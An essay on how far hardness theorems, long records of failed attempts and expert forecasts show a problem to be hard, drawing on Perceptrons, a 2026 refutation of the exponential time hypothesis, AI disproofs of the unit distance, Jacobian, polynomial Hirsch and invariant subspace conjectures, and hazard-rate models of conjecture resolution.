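Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) is about simple neural networks that classify images. Each unit computes a vote from some of the pixels. The network multiplies the votes by trained weights, adds them up and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Minsky and Papert proved that such a network can determine whether the number of black pixels is odd only if at least one unit takes all the pixels as input.

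The smallest case has two pixels and units that each take one pixel as input. The network must output "yes" when exactly one pixel is black. With weights a and b and a threshold t, this requires a > t and b > t. Two white pixels must give "no", so t cannot be negative, and therefore a + b > t. The network then wrongly outputs "yes" when both pixels are black.

A second layer removes the problem. One unit fires if at least one pixel is black, another fires if both are, and an output unit outputs "yes" if only the first fires. Minsky and Papert knew that several layers could compute more, but there was no good method for training them. They judged intuitively that the extension to many layers would be sterile, and called for research to confirm or reject this.

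In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train networks with several layers. The method works backward from the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to an error. Others had found it earlier, but few had noticed. Interest in neural networks had fallen after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969, though historians disagree about how much the book contributed. Any damage it did came from its unproven guess that adding layers would not help, which turned out to be wrong. Its theorems about one-layer networks still hold.

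### A hardness assumption that failed

In all three cases, practice advanced while the theorem remained true. By contrast, when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) in October 2026, practice did not advance.

Researchers had used ETH to prove conditional hardness results, which show that a problem is hard if some conjecture is true. For example, a standard translation turns a 3-SAT formula into a network whose points can be coloured with three colours, so that no two linked points match, exactly when the formula has a solution. The network's size is proportional to the number of variables and clauses in the formula, so an algorithm for colouring that ran in much less than exponential time would have solved 3-SAT faster than ETH allowed. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, estimate that the literature contains hundreds if not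 thousands of such results.

The history of 3-SAT algorithms had seemed to support the hypothesis. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) mentions a 1985 algorithm that takes about 1.618ⁿ steps for n variables, compared with 2ⁿ for trying every assignment. By 1999 the best base was about 1.33, and twenty years later it was still about 1.307. Progress had slowed greatly while the base was still well above 1, as one would expect if exponential running time was unavoidable.

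ETH asserts that there is a single constant c > 0 for which every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about 2^(cn) steps. To refute it, as *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) points out, it is enough to show that for each c > 0, however small, some algorithm takes about 2^(cn) steps. Shiva Kintali posted a simplified version of OpenAI's proof in this form on the day of the announcement.

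### How the new algorithm works

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains OpenAI's main idea with a puzzle about three switches. The puzzle has two rules: switch 1 or switch 2 must be on, and switch 2 or switch 3 must be on. The task is to count the settings that satisfy both rules, of which there are five.

Counting is much cheaper when a puzzle splits. With 100 switches in two halves of 50 and no rule connecting the halves, one can count each half separately and multiply, which takes about 2 × 2⁵⁰ trials instead of 2¹⁰⁰. The small puzzle does not split because both rules use switch 2. The algorithm gets around this by changing the puzzle gradually:

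1. Give each rule a score of 1 for a setting that satisfies it and 0 otherwise. Multiply the two scores for each setting and add up the products, which gives 5.
2. In the second rule, replace switch 2 with a blend: (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3. The sum is now 5 − 2T.
3. At T = 1 the second rule involves only switch 3, so the puzzle splits. Switches 1 and 2 have three good settings and switch 3 has one, which gives 3 × 1 = 3.
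4. One point and the slope determine a straight line. Going back from 3 at T = 1 along a slope of −2 gives 5 at T = 0, which is the original count.

In a large puzzle the sum is a curve of higher degree, so the algorithm needs its value and rates of change at several settings of T. The puzzle also never splits completely, so the algorithm has to pass summaries between the groups, such as how many switches in a group are on, and go through every combination of these. Smaller groups require more summaries, and fewer settings of T require more rates of change. The hard part of the proof is keeping the work for all of these far below 2ⁿ at once. OpenAI's appendix uses a different method, which combines tables along a network and gives a slightly better bound.

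### Why practice did not change

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the claimed refutation's parameters to calculate when its two algorithms start to do anything other than try every possibility. The better one, in the appendix, does so only when the number of variables and clauses reaches at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹, a number with 39,457 digits. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so on any input that fits into a computer's memory, the algorithm is an exhaustive search.

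Other estimates measure slightly different things. Dias and Lima estimated when the proof guarantees a running time below 2ⁿ. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimated when Anthropic's proved bound beats the best earlier algorithms, and then improved the construction.

| Algorithm | What happens at this size | Size needed |
|---|---|---|
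| OpenAI, main text | Stops being exhaustive search (Szeider) | 2^(10¹⁰) variables |
| OpenAI, appendix | Stops being exhaustive search (Szeider) | 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses |
| OpenAI, appendix, limited number of clauses per variable | Guaranteed to beat 2ⁿ (Dias and Lima) | Over 2^(10⁹) variables and clauses |
| Anthropic, as many clauses as variables | Beats earlier algorithms (Majdoddin) | 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses, or 2⁴²⁰ after improvements |
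| Anthropic, any 3-SAT formula | Beats earlier algorithms (Majdoddin) | 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables, or an estimated 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) after improvements |

The numbers are so large because the saving grows extremely slowly. Suppose the constant in front of the new exponent, n·log log n/√(log n), were 1, which is generous, and the logarithms were to base 2. For a million variables, the new exponent would be about 0.97n, while the old algorithm, with base 1.307, has an exponent of only 0.39n. The new algorithm would match the old one at around 2⁵⁶⁰ variables.

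Better engineering is unlikely to fix this. Majdoddin proved that, going by the main term of the running time, no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can gain anything for general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, whatever its constants. OpenAI's algorithm falls outside that class, but its constants are so large that the crossover stays near 2^(370,000) variables even with improvements that Majdoddin considered justified but did not prove.

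Practice had also never depended on the hypothesis. SAT solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with millions of variables because those formulas have structure that the worst case lacks. Engineers choose encryption key lengths based on the best known attacks, which the new algorithms do not improve. One can write the search for a 128-bit key as a 3-SAT formula, but the formula has thousands of variables, so even with a noticeably smaller exponent, solving it would take more work than trying all 2¹²⁸ keys.

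By contrast, Fortnow had written in his June post on Computational Complexity that AI and other advances were already delivering most of the practical benefits people had hoped for from P = NP, while cryptographic codes remained secure and the formal question stayed open.

### What changed in theory

Some conclusions have been reversed. In the Cluster Editing problem, the task is to turn a network into separate groups whose members are all linked to each other by adding or removing at most k links. Cao and Chen conjectured that an algorithm could solve it in time that grows less than exponentially in k. Others soon proved that no such algorithm exists if ETH is true. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) provides one. The earlier proof is still correct, since it shows only that the conjecture and ETH cannot both be true. But it gave anyone who assumed ETH a reason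 to stop looking for an algorithm that exists.

The hardness proof for Cluster Editing translated 3-SAT into Cluster Editing, but the new algorithm needed a translation in the other direction, into a formula whose size is proportional to k. Such translations exist for some other problems, including Independent Set, the search for a large set of points with no links between them. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists problems for which none is known, most of which require a connected solution. A natural way to express connectedness is to record, for each of n points, a neighbour in a tree. Each record takes about log n bits, so the formula has about n log n variables, and the extra factor of log n more than cancels the saving.

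Most of the old results survive in a weaker form. In 1990, Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed a more cautious conjecture, the satisfiability hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues show that it is equivalent to the claim that 3-SAT has no algorithm taking 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms do not violate this, because n/√(log n) eventually exceeds n^(1−ε) for every such ε. Where ETH used to rule out algorithms for a problem with exponents growing more slowly than n, the satisfiability hypothesis rules out exponents of n^0.99 or less. Brunner and colleagues use this to object to a *WIRED* headline that called decades of computer science research "irrelevant".

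But the weaker hypothesis cannot distinguish an exponent of n from one of n log n, a distinction on which researchers had spent much effort. Brunner and colleagues also list weaker assumptions to fall back on if this one fails too. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) cites the failures of ETH and the 3SUM conjecture as reasons to prove lower bounds that need no hypothesis, even if only for restricted kinds of computation.

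### How to read a hardness theorem

Five questions help in judging how much a theorem restricts practice, and they apply equally to impossibility theorems about AI alignment.

- Does it concern the worst case or the typical one? The simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947 for US Air Force planning and which companies took up in the 1950s, takes exponentially many steps on problems that Victor Klee and George Minty constructed in 1972. On the problems companies actually have, it is usually fast.
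- Does it exclude approximate solutions? The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard even for points on a map, but for any fixed percentage above zero, a polynomial-time algorithm finds a trip at most that much longer than the shortest.
- Which resources and tools does it restrict, and from what size? Any method that sorts n items by comparing pairs needs about n log₂ n comparisons in the worst case. Sorting numbers digit by digit uses no comparisons and can be faster.
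- Which unproved assumptions does it need? The result about Cluster Editing needed ETH.
- Would a weaker goal be good enough? No program can decide for every other program whether it will stop. A tool that sometimes answers "don't know" is possible, and Microsoft researchers built one in the 2000s that proved that parts of real device drivers always finish.

An intractable problem can remain intractable even when an approximate solution would be good enough. In a 3-SAT formula whose clauses each have three different variables, a random assignment of true and false satisfies each clause with probability 7/8. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that guaranteeing any fixed fraction of satisfied clauses above 7/8 is NP-hard, even for formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied at once.

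OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture extends such limits to many other tasks. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, reprints a talk abstract by Dana Moshkovitz of the University of Texas at Austin that gives the exact statement. The conjecture concerns equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns, up to multiples of a large prime. Even when some assignment satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies 1% is NP-hard.

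Claude Shannon's 1948 theorem sets a maximum rate for sending data reliably over a noisy channel, and it passes nearly every test on the list. The limit applies to typical noise, holds even if a small chance of error is allowed and however much computing power is available, and doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture about algorithms. Engineers spent decades approaching it and came very close from the 1990s on, but nobody has exceeded it. The only way to send data reliably at a higher rate is to change the channel, for example by using more power or bandwidth.

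Consensus, protein folding and neural networks are not a fair sample, because they are well known precisely for having practical solutions that a theorem did not rule out. Even in these cases, the time from theorem to solution varied widely, from about five years for Paxos to 17 for training networks with several layers and 22 for AlphaFold. Minsky and Papert recognized in 1969 that their results did not cover networks with several layers, but they misjudged what such networks could do.

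## What does a long record of failed attempts show?

Most open problems have neither an impossibility theorem nor a barrier theorem. Outsiders can see only how long such a problem has been open and how often people have tried to solve it. But a problem can stay open for a long time, through many attempts, without being hard.

### How long conjectures last

The hazard rate of a problem is the chance, per year or per unit of effort, that somebody solves it if nobody has yet. In 2014 the research group AI Impacts listed conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the years they were posed and settled, and updated the list in 2020. Bergal reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the data closely. The method also accounts for conjectures that are still unsolved.

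An exponential curve implies a constant hazard rate. With a half-life of 117 years, 2^(−10/117), or 94%, of open conjectures survive another decade, so each has about a 6% chance of being solved in the next decade, whether it was posed last year or in 1850. Taken literally, the curve means that a problem's age doesn't help predict how much longer it will stay open.

But individual conjectures could have different rates even if the rate for the whole list is constant. Suppose half of all conjectures have a 5% chance of being solved each year and the other half have a 0.5% chance. The average for unsolved conjectures starts at 2.75% and falls to about 0.9% after 50 years, because by then nine out of ten belong to the harder half. Age would be a good sign of hardness in this example, even though no conjecture's rate ever changed. If the real list is mixed in this way, something else must have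 kept the overall rate from falling, and the growing number of mathematicians is an obvious candidate.

A 2010 *New Scientist* article by Arbesman and Courtland used 18 solved problems to estimate a 50% chance that somebody would settle P versus NP by 2024. A reader objected that a sample of solved problems leaves out the ones that remain open. Hisano and Sornette (2012) responded to the article in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, using 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 solved and 84 open. They found that a constant solution rate of 0.01 per year fits reasonably well, which means a half-life of about 69 years, or about a 10% chance of a solution per decade.

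They then gave several reasons not to rely on this result. The number of new conjectures had tripled about every 55 years, roughly in step with the world's population, so conditions were never stable enough to reveal one underlying rate. The list also seemed to be missing many conjectures that had lasted between a few years and a few decades, because people usually record a conjecture only after it has gone unsolved for a while. Finally, three other types of curve fitted the data about as well as the exponential one. Bergal adds that people may be more likely to remember old conjectures that were solved.

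Hisano and Sornette still offered a best guess of 41% for the chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. A constant rate of 0.01 per year gives this figure for the 53 years from 1971 to 2024. But by 2012, 41 of those years had passed without a solution, and under a constant rate only the remaining 12 count. The chance of a solution in those 12 years is 11%, or about 13% if the rate grows by 2% a year.

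### Effort instead of years

A problem that a thousand people worked on for a decade has a different record from one that nobody worked on for a century. In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt therefore measures the resources put into a problem instead of the years it has been open. He considers one-off problems whose difficulty is unknown even to within a factor of ten, and assumes that each takes a fixed but unknown amount of resources to solve.

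Someone who knows nothing about the scale of a problem's difficulty should not favour any particular scale. This leads to a power law, in which the probability that the problem needs more than z units of effort is proportional to z^(−α), where α sets how quickly the probability falls as z grows. After z units without success, the chance that the next unit brings a solution is α/z. The chance that the problem is still unsolved when total effort has doubled is (2z)^(−α) / z^(−α) = 2^(−α), so the chance of solving it by then is 1 − 2^(−α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 19% for α = 0.3.

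In this model, the further effort needed for a given chance of success is proportional to the effort already spent. With α = 0.3, a problem still unsolved after ten person-years of work has a 19% chance of being solved in the next ten. After a thousand person-years, the chance of a solution in the next ten is only 0.3%, and it takes another thousand to bring the chance to 19%.

The power law is compatible with a constant yearly chance of a solution. If total effort grows by 2% a year, in line with Hisano and Sornette's figure for new conjectures, it doubles every 35 years. A 19% chance of a solution per doubling then gives a half-life of about 116 years, almost exactly the AI Impacts figure. The agreement is partly luck, because the growth rate is rough and effort on a single problem rarely grows so smoothly. But the calculation shows how the yearly chance could stay constant while each additional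 year of one person's work became less likely to succeed.

Cotton-Barratt points out two weaknesses of the power law. It implies that every problem has a solution, and it gives some chance of success at every moment, even when specialists can see that they are far from a solution. He prefers a simpler approximation, in which the effort required is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between a plausible minimum and maximum. If a problem might need anything up to a thousand times the effort spent so far, the chance of solving it before total effort doubles is log 2 / log 1000, or about 10%.

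### When failures count separately

These models assume that each unit of effort tests something new. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious approach has a 0.02 chance of solving a hard problem and a 0.3 chance of solving an easy one. It fails with probability 0.98 on the hard problem and 0.7 on the easy one, so one failure multiplies the odds that a problem is hard by 1.4. Five independent failures multiply the odds by 1.4⁵, or about 5.4. If 10% of problems are hard, five independent failures raise the probability that a given problem is hard from 10% to 37%.

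Now suppose that five teams tried the same method, which either works on this problem or doesn't. Once the first team has failed, the other four failures are expected. The five failures therefore count as one, with a ratio of 1.4 to 1, and the probability rises only to 13%.

Most real attempts are somewhere in between. The Jacobian conjecture shows how failures can become linked. According to 李, in *Fable“证伪”雅可比猜想，一纸公式破解百年数学难题！*, the number theorist Yitang Zhang worked on it for his doctorate, and his supervisor told him to build on a lemma that later turned out to be false. Any other attempt that relied on the same lemma would also have failed, however good the rest of the argument.

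In convergent failure, many attempts break down at the same obstacle, which may come from the problem itself or from an idea the attempts share. If the attempts started from different ideas, the obstacle probably comes from the problem. The parity problem is such an obstacle for every method that uses only a sieve's counts. The number of people involved does not distinguish these cases, because members of a field learn the same techniques and usually hear the same opinion about which answer is right.

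### Trying to prove something false

People may also have been trying to prove a false statement. Every such attempt fails, whatever its method, even if a counterexample would be easy to find.

In the example above, five failed proofs favour "false" over "true and easy to prove" by 1/0.7⁵, or about 6 to 1. They favour "false" over "true and hard to prove" by only 1/0.98⁵, or 1.1 to 1, and even 50 independent failures would raise this ratio only to 2.7 to 1. Failed proofs can therefore show that a statement is not an easy theorem, but they do little to distinguish hard theorems from false statements. They also don't show how hard a disproof would be, since nobody was attempting one.

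AI systems refuted four well-known conjectures or hopes of this kind between May and December 2026.

### Unit distances

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He found an arrangement with slightly more than n such pairs and conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every ε > 0, the maximum stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The best upper bound, about n^(4/3), dates from 1984. Noga Alon of Princeton believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry has thought about the problem.

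Erdős's arrangement is a square grid. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², each point far from the edge has 16 others at a distance of √65. At a distance of √1105, where 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17, it has 32, and each further suitable prime factor doubles the number. Shrinking the grid makes the chosen distance 1.

On 20 May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the unit distance conjecture, which had been open for 80 years. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof that takes a few pages for readers who know some algebraic number theory. The proof treats grid points as numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers, then replaces these numbers with richer number systems. One can rank such systems by degree, the number of whole numbers needed to specify one element, and the grid has degree 2. The new arrangements of n points have at least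 n^(1+δ) pairs at unit distance, and Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014.

Sawin also explains why others who tried to generalize the grid would probably have given up. The natural approach is to fix one richer system and take larger and larger pieces of it. Every choice of system gives the same lower bound that Erdős had in 1946, so they would have seen no sign that changing the system could help. The OpenAI model avoided this obstacle, which came from keeping the system fixed, by limiting the size of the elements and letting the degree grow without bound.

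Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using varying systems of limited degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but considered it a "very scary dynamic" that often fails and takes a long time to explore. Timothy Gowers had thought about the problem a little and never considered that the conjecture might be false.

Thomas Bloom, who had put the problem on a list of the top ten Erdős problems a month before its solution, thinks that finding the counterexample required a good mathematician to meet four conditions:

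1. spend significant time on the problem;
2. seriously try to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős had always said it was true;
3. believe that other number systems were worth exploring;
4. know enough about towers of such systems to see that existing theory supplies the right ones.

If one mathematician in ten met each condition, independently of the others, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. So a problem can stay open for a long time even if no single step is very difficult. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the expertise of the paper's nine authors would have found a counterexample a month earlier if it had spent as much time looking for one as the nine spent studying the AI's. But nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group.

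Gowers describes this kind of difficulty in terms of the shortest series of hints from which experts can reconstruct a proof. If the series is k bits long and the experts then need time t, the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + t, because experts without hints could try all 2ᵏ possible series. For unit distances, the first hint might be to look for a counterexample, which takes one bit, although it is worth more to someone who believes the conjecture. Gowers guesses that the total is fairly small, and much smaller than for the related problem of how few different distances n points can have.

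Erdős posed the distinct distances and unit distances problems in the same 1946 paper. In Computational Complexity's *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026), Gasarch contrasts their histories. Work on distinct distances improved steadily for decades. Around 2005 researchers observed that existing techniques could not get past about n^(8/9), and in 2011 Larry Guth and Nets Katz used new ones to reach n/log n, which nearly settles the question. The unit distances problem saw very little progress but turned out to have the shorter solution, partly because people had mostly been trying to prove a bound that is false.

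### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture was open for 87 years before a counterexample made of three short polynomials refuted it. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) reports that mathematicians had already proved the conjecture for all maps of degree at most 2, and for maps of degree up to 100 in two dimensions. They had also shown that proving it for a special type of cubic map in every dimension would prove the whole conjecture.

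One result, which Gao calls an early warning, gave reason to doubt the conjecture. Sergey Pinchuk had constructed a map of the real plane whose Jacobian determinant is never zero but which still sends different points to the same place. The determinant varies from point to point, so the map did not contradict the conjecture.

The idea behind the 2026 counterexample is classical. For a suitable curve, three tangent lines pass through a typical point of the plane. Each point on the curve and distance along its tangent can be mapped to the point reached, so this map sends three inputs to a typical output. It also folds the plane along the curve, which the conjecture's condition forbids. Adding a third variable and rescaling moves the fold to infinity, where the condition does not apply, and the map still sends three inputs to one output.

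Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, afterwards looked for a way he could have found the counterexample without AI. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), he explains that no component of an invertible polynomial map can be a product of simpler polynomials. He therefore chose x + x²y + x³z, which is divisible by x, as one component and looked for two others that would make the determinant constant. By taking the simplest option at each step, he reduced the search to a few equations for unknown coefficients, ending with 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0. Its solution, λ = −2/3, gives a map equivalent to the AI's.

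A good undergraduate could do the algebra. But van den Essen knew that a counterexample existed and that one of its components was such a product. He writes that he at first thought it too much to hope that the simpler polynomial x + x²y could be part of a counterexample in three dimensions, but his own construction shows that it can be.

According to 李, earlier claimed refutations of the conjecture had failed, so people had tried to disprove it as well as prove it. The successful search began when a friend raised the question during the World Cup final. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions, where the 2026 construction does not apply.

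### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

A polytope is a shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions. Its diameter is the largest number of edges you may need to follow to get from one corner to another. In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked whether the diameter of a polytope with n sides in d dimensions is always at most n − d. A cube has six sides in three dimensions, so the limit would be three edges, and three are enough. The question matters for the simplex method, which works by moving along these edges.

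In 2010, Francisco Santos found a polytope that slightly exceeds Hirsch's limit. Researchers then turned to whether any polynomial in n and d is a valid limit, and they disagreed about the answer, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* The best limits known had an exponent that grows with the logarithm of d. Gil Kalai, who had proved the first such limit with Daniel Kleitman in 1992, organized an open online collaboration on the question. It was one of the 16 "polymath" projects that Kalai (2026) mentions in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*.

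OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture on 24 November 2026. It runs to 57 pages (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*). The conjecture's falsity is a weaker explanation for the failed attempts here, since many specialists had suspected it was false and still could not refute it. The length of the disproof also suggests that the problem required more than trying to disprove the conjecture instead of proving it, though the first proof of a result is often longer than necessary.

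### Invariant subspaces

A square matrix of complex numbers always has an eigenvector, a nonzero vector that the matrix simply multiplies by a number. The line through that vector is an invariant subspace, because the matrix maps it into itself. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than {0} and the whole space. One such Hilbert space consists of the infinite lists of numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. The operator that moves every entry of a list one place to the right and puts a zero in front has no eigenvector, but the lists that begin with zero form an invariant subspace, because the operator maps them to lists that also begin with zero.

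Mathematicians had worked on the problem since at least the early 1950s. They had proved that several large classes of operators have invariant subspaces. A 1973 proof covered every operator that commutes with a nonzero "compact" operator, a kind that closely resembles a finite matrix. Per Enflo and Charles Read had constructed operators without invariant subspaces on more general spaces in the 1970s and 1980s, but the constructions were long and did not carry over to Hilbert spaces. In 2023 Enflo posted a proof that no such operator exists on a Hilbert space.

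On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a counterexample for the invariant subspace problem on a Hilbert space, found by an internal Claude model. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), reports that the paper has five pages and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers. The answer was short even though people had spent half a century looking for both a proof and a counterexample.

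### Comparing the four

| Problem | Time open | What people had tried | Length of the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | 80 years | Mostly proofs of the upper limit; a few attempts to generalize the grid | A few pages after simplification |
| Jacobian conjecture, three or more dimensions | 87 years | Proofs for low degrees, reductions to cubic maps, mistaken refutations | Three polynomials |
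| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture | 16 years as the main question, 69 since Hirsch's | Better upper limits, counterexamples to the stricter version | 57 pages |
| Invariant subspaces in Hilbert spaces | Over 70 years | Proofs for special classes, counterexamples in other spaces | Five pages |

The age of a problem's record did not predict the length of its solution, since the three problems with the oldest records had the shortest solutions. A shared belief and habit explain much of the delay in the unit distance case, but the delays in the other three cases are harder to explain this way. The solutions for the Jacobian conjecture and invariant subspaces may have been short but very difficult to find, so these two problems may still have been hard in the sense of total effort.

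These four conjectures cannot show how often long-standing conjectures are false, because all four were refuted by counterexamples. In 2026, AI also proved famous statements that most experts had believed, including the Riemann hypothesis. Daniel Litt, who co-wrote the unit distance paper with eight others, thinks well-known problems with short, clever solutions have been rare, but suspects many more will soon turn up.

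### Telling the explanations apart

Before a problem is solved, an outsider could first check whether the failed attempts aimed to prove the conjecture or to disprove it. Bloom thinks that most of the work on unit distances went into proving the conjecture. This was visible in the literature before May 2026, so the decades of failure showed little about how hard a disproof would be. The same check would have shown that attempts on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture were more evenly divided between proof and disproof.

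It also helps to count the bodies of knowledge that people had applied rather than the people. Gasarch notes that algebraic number theory is not a standard tool in combinatorial geometry, although all the ideas needed for the counterexample already existed. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Litt and Wood were among those who knew the relevant theory, but they had barely worked on the problem or had never heard of it. If specialists in one field have exhausted their methods and those in neighbouring fields have hardly looked at the problem, the failures belong closer to the 1.4 end of the scale than to the 5.4 end.

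If failed attempts share an obstacle, researchers can ask exactly which cases it covers. Sawin's calculation covers any fixed number system, and stating it that way would have made the exception visible. A theorem about the obstacle is better than a general impression that nothing works, because proving a theorem requires stating its assumptions.

Evidence from similar statements is less reliable than it looks. For three of the four conjectures, a close relative was already known to be false. The counterexamples were Pinchuk's real map, Santos's polytope, and the operators of Enflo and Read. For the unit distance conjecture, the evidence wrongly suggested that the conjecture was true. As OpenAI (2026) noted in its announcement, mathematicians had proved that it holds, in some sense, for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. True statements can also have false relatives. In 1936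 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that closely resembles the one in the Riemann hypothesis but violates the corresponding statement.

The most direct test is to try an approach that is missing from the record, for example by asking a few specialists from another field to spend a month trying to refute a conjecture that everyone else is trying to prove. Wood estimates that this would have been enough for the unit distance problem. A failed attempt would also be informative, because it would be the first of its kind. But nobody can list all the missing approaches in advance, so a problem can withstand several such attempts and still have a short solution.

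AI systems now routinely carry out part of this test. OpenAI gave its model a collection of Erdős problems, and a commenter on Gasarch's post points out that the prompt asked for a proof or a disproof. According to Arul Shankar, another of the nine authors, the model spent most of its reasoning trying to construct a counterexample.

### What new tools do to an old rate

Using a hazard rate estimated from the past assumes that future attempts will resemble earlier ones. At the AI Impacts rate, about one conjecture should be resolved every two years from a list of 84 open conjectures like Hisano and Sornette's. That estimate is for human mathematicians working at their historical pace and doesn't account for a change of tools.

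The power law handles a change in quantity better, because it is based on effort. If AI systems raise the total effort on a problem a thousandfold, effort doubles about ten times, and with α = 0.3 the chance of a solution is 87%. At the previous growth rate of 2% a year, ten doublings would have taken about 350 years. But an hour of an AI system's work is not equivalent to any fixed number of human hours, and the main effect is on the kind of attempts made. A tool that combines distant fields and does not share the specialists' expectations produces attempts that are more independent of the earlier ones, so the earlier failures are weaker evidence about its chances.

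The range of problems such a tool can solve may also change quickly. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported that AI's greatest successes in mathematics had been on problems posed by Erdős. An estimate that raised the hazard rate only for those problems would have been out of date by November.

The 2026 solution rate is not a safe replacement for the old one, because a new tool quickly solves the problems within its reach, and the rate then falls until the tool improves. The model behind OpenAI's October release made progress on about 9% of the problems it attempted, and a second run on the rest would probably solve a much smaller share.

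AI makes it possible to measure a known solver's success rate per unit of effort on a single problem, much like timing a SAT solver. The history of human attempts never allowed this. After the model had refuted the unit distance conjecture, OpenAI ran its models on the problem again with different amounts of computing and recorded how often they succeeded. For a problem that no run has solved, repeated runs give only an upper limit on the success rate. After 100 failed runs, that solver's rate is probably below 3% per run, but a different solver could still succeed on its first attempt.

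## How well have experts predicted which problems would last?

Specialists know much more about an open problem than its age and failed attempts, so their judgement might be a better guide to its hardness than either. Testing this requires forecasts recorded before the problem was solved. Until recently hardly anyone recorded such forecasts, and the best-known examples are stories people told decades later.

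### Hilbert and Minkowski

In a lecture in Göttingen around 1920, David Hilbert reportedly ranked three problems. He hoped to live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He thought the youngest people in the room might live to see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. He said nobody present would live to see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

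Hilbert wrongly expected the Riemann hypothesis to be proved first, then Fermat's last theorem, and then the transcendence of 2^√2. Rodion Kuzmin proved that 2^√2 is transcendental in 1930, Andrew Wiles completed the proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1994 with help from Richard Taylor, and the Riemann hypothesis was still open in 2026.

The story comes from Constance Reid's 1970 biography of Hilbert, which relies on Carl Ludwig Siegel's memory of his student days some fifty years earlier. People also tend to retell forecasts that fail this neatly and forget the dull ones. Another remark attributed to Hilbert, which Aaronson (2026) repeats in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, suggests the opposite. Hilbert supposedly said that if he woke up after sleeping for a thousand years, he would first ask whether anybody had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

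Even if the story is accurate, it shows little about Hilbert's judgement, because a random ranking of three problems comes out exactly reversed one time in six. His reasons are more interesting. He was hopeful about the Riemann hypothesis because of recent progress, which turned out to be a poor guide. He also said, correctly, that Fermat's last theorem seemed to need entirely new methods.

Larry Washington, a number theorist at the University of Maryland, did better with Fermat. When Gasarch asked him in 1989 when the theorem would be proved, he said within ten years, according to Computational Complexity's *Problem X won't be solved in MY lifetime* (2022). Washington could point to a specific route, since Ken Ribet had shown in 1986 that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves. Wiles then proved enough of that conjecture to establish the theorem. For the Riemann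 hypothesis, Washington predicted "In your lifetime but not in mine." He is about ten years older than Gasarch, who was sceptical of such precision. According to a reply under the post, there had probably been recent progress on the hypothesis when Washington said this, but it had since died down.

Reid also tells a story about Hermann Minkowski, who told a class that the four-colour theorem was still unproved only because third-rate mathematicians had worked on it. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. He began a proof on the spot, continued for weeks, and then announced that heaven was angry at his arrogance. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976, 67 years after Minkowski's death in 1909, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 configurations. Minkowski's failure was stronger evidence of hardness than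 failures by weak mathematicians, which showed little, as with the circle-squarers who wrote to the Paris Academy.

### Polls and prizes

Gasarch polled computer scientists about P versus NP in 2002, 2012 and 2019. The share who believed P ≠ NP rose from 61% to 83% to 88%, but the share who expected a solution before 2100 changed little overall, going from 62% to 53% to 66%.

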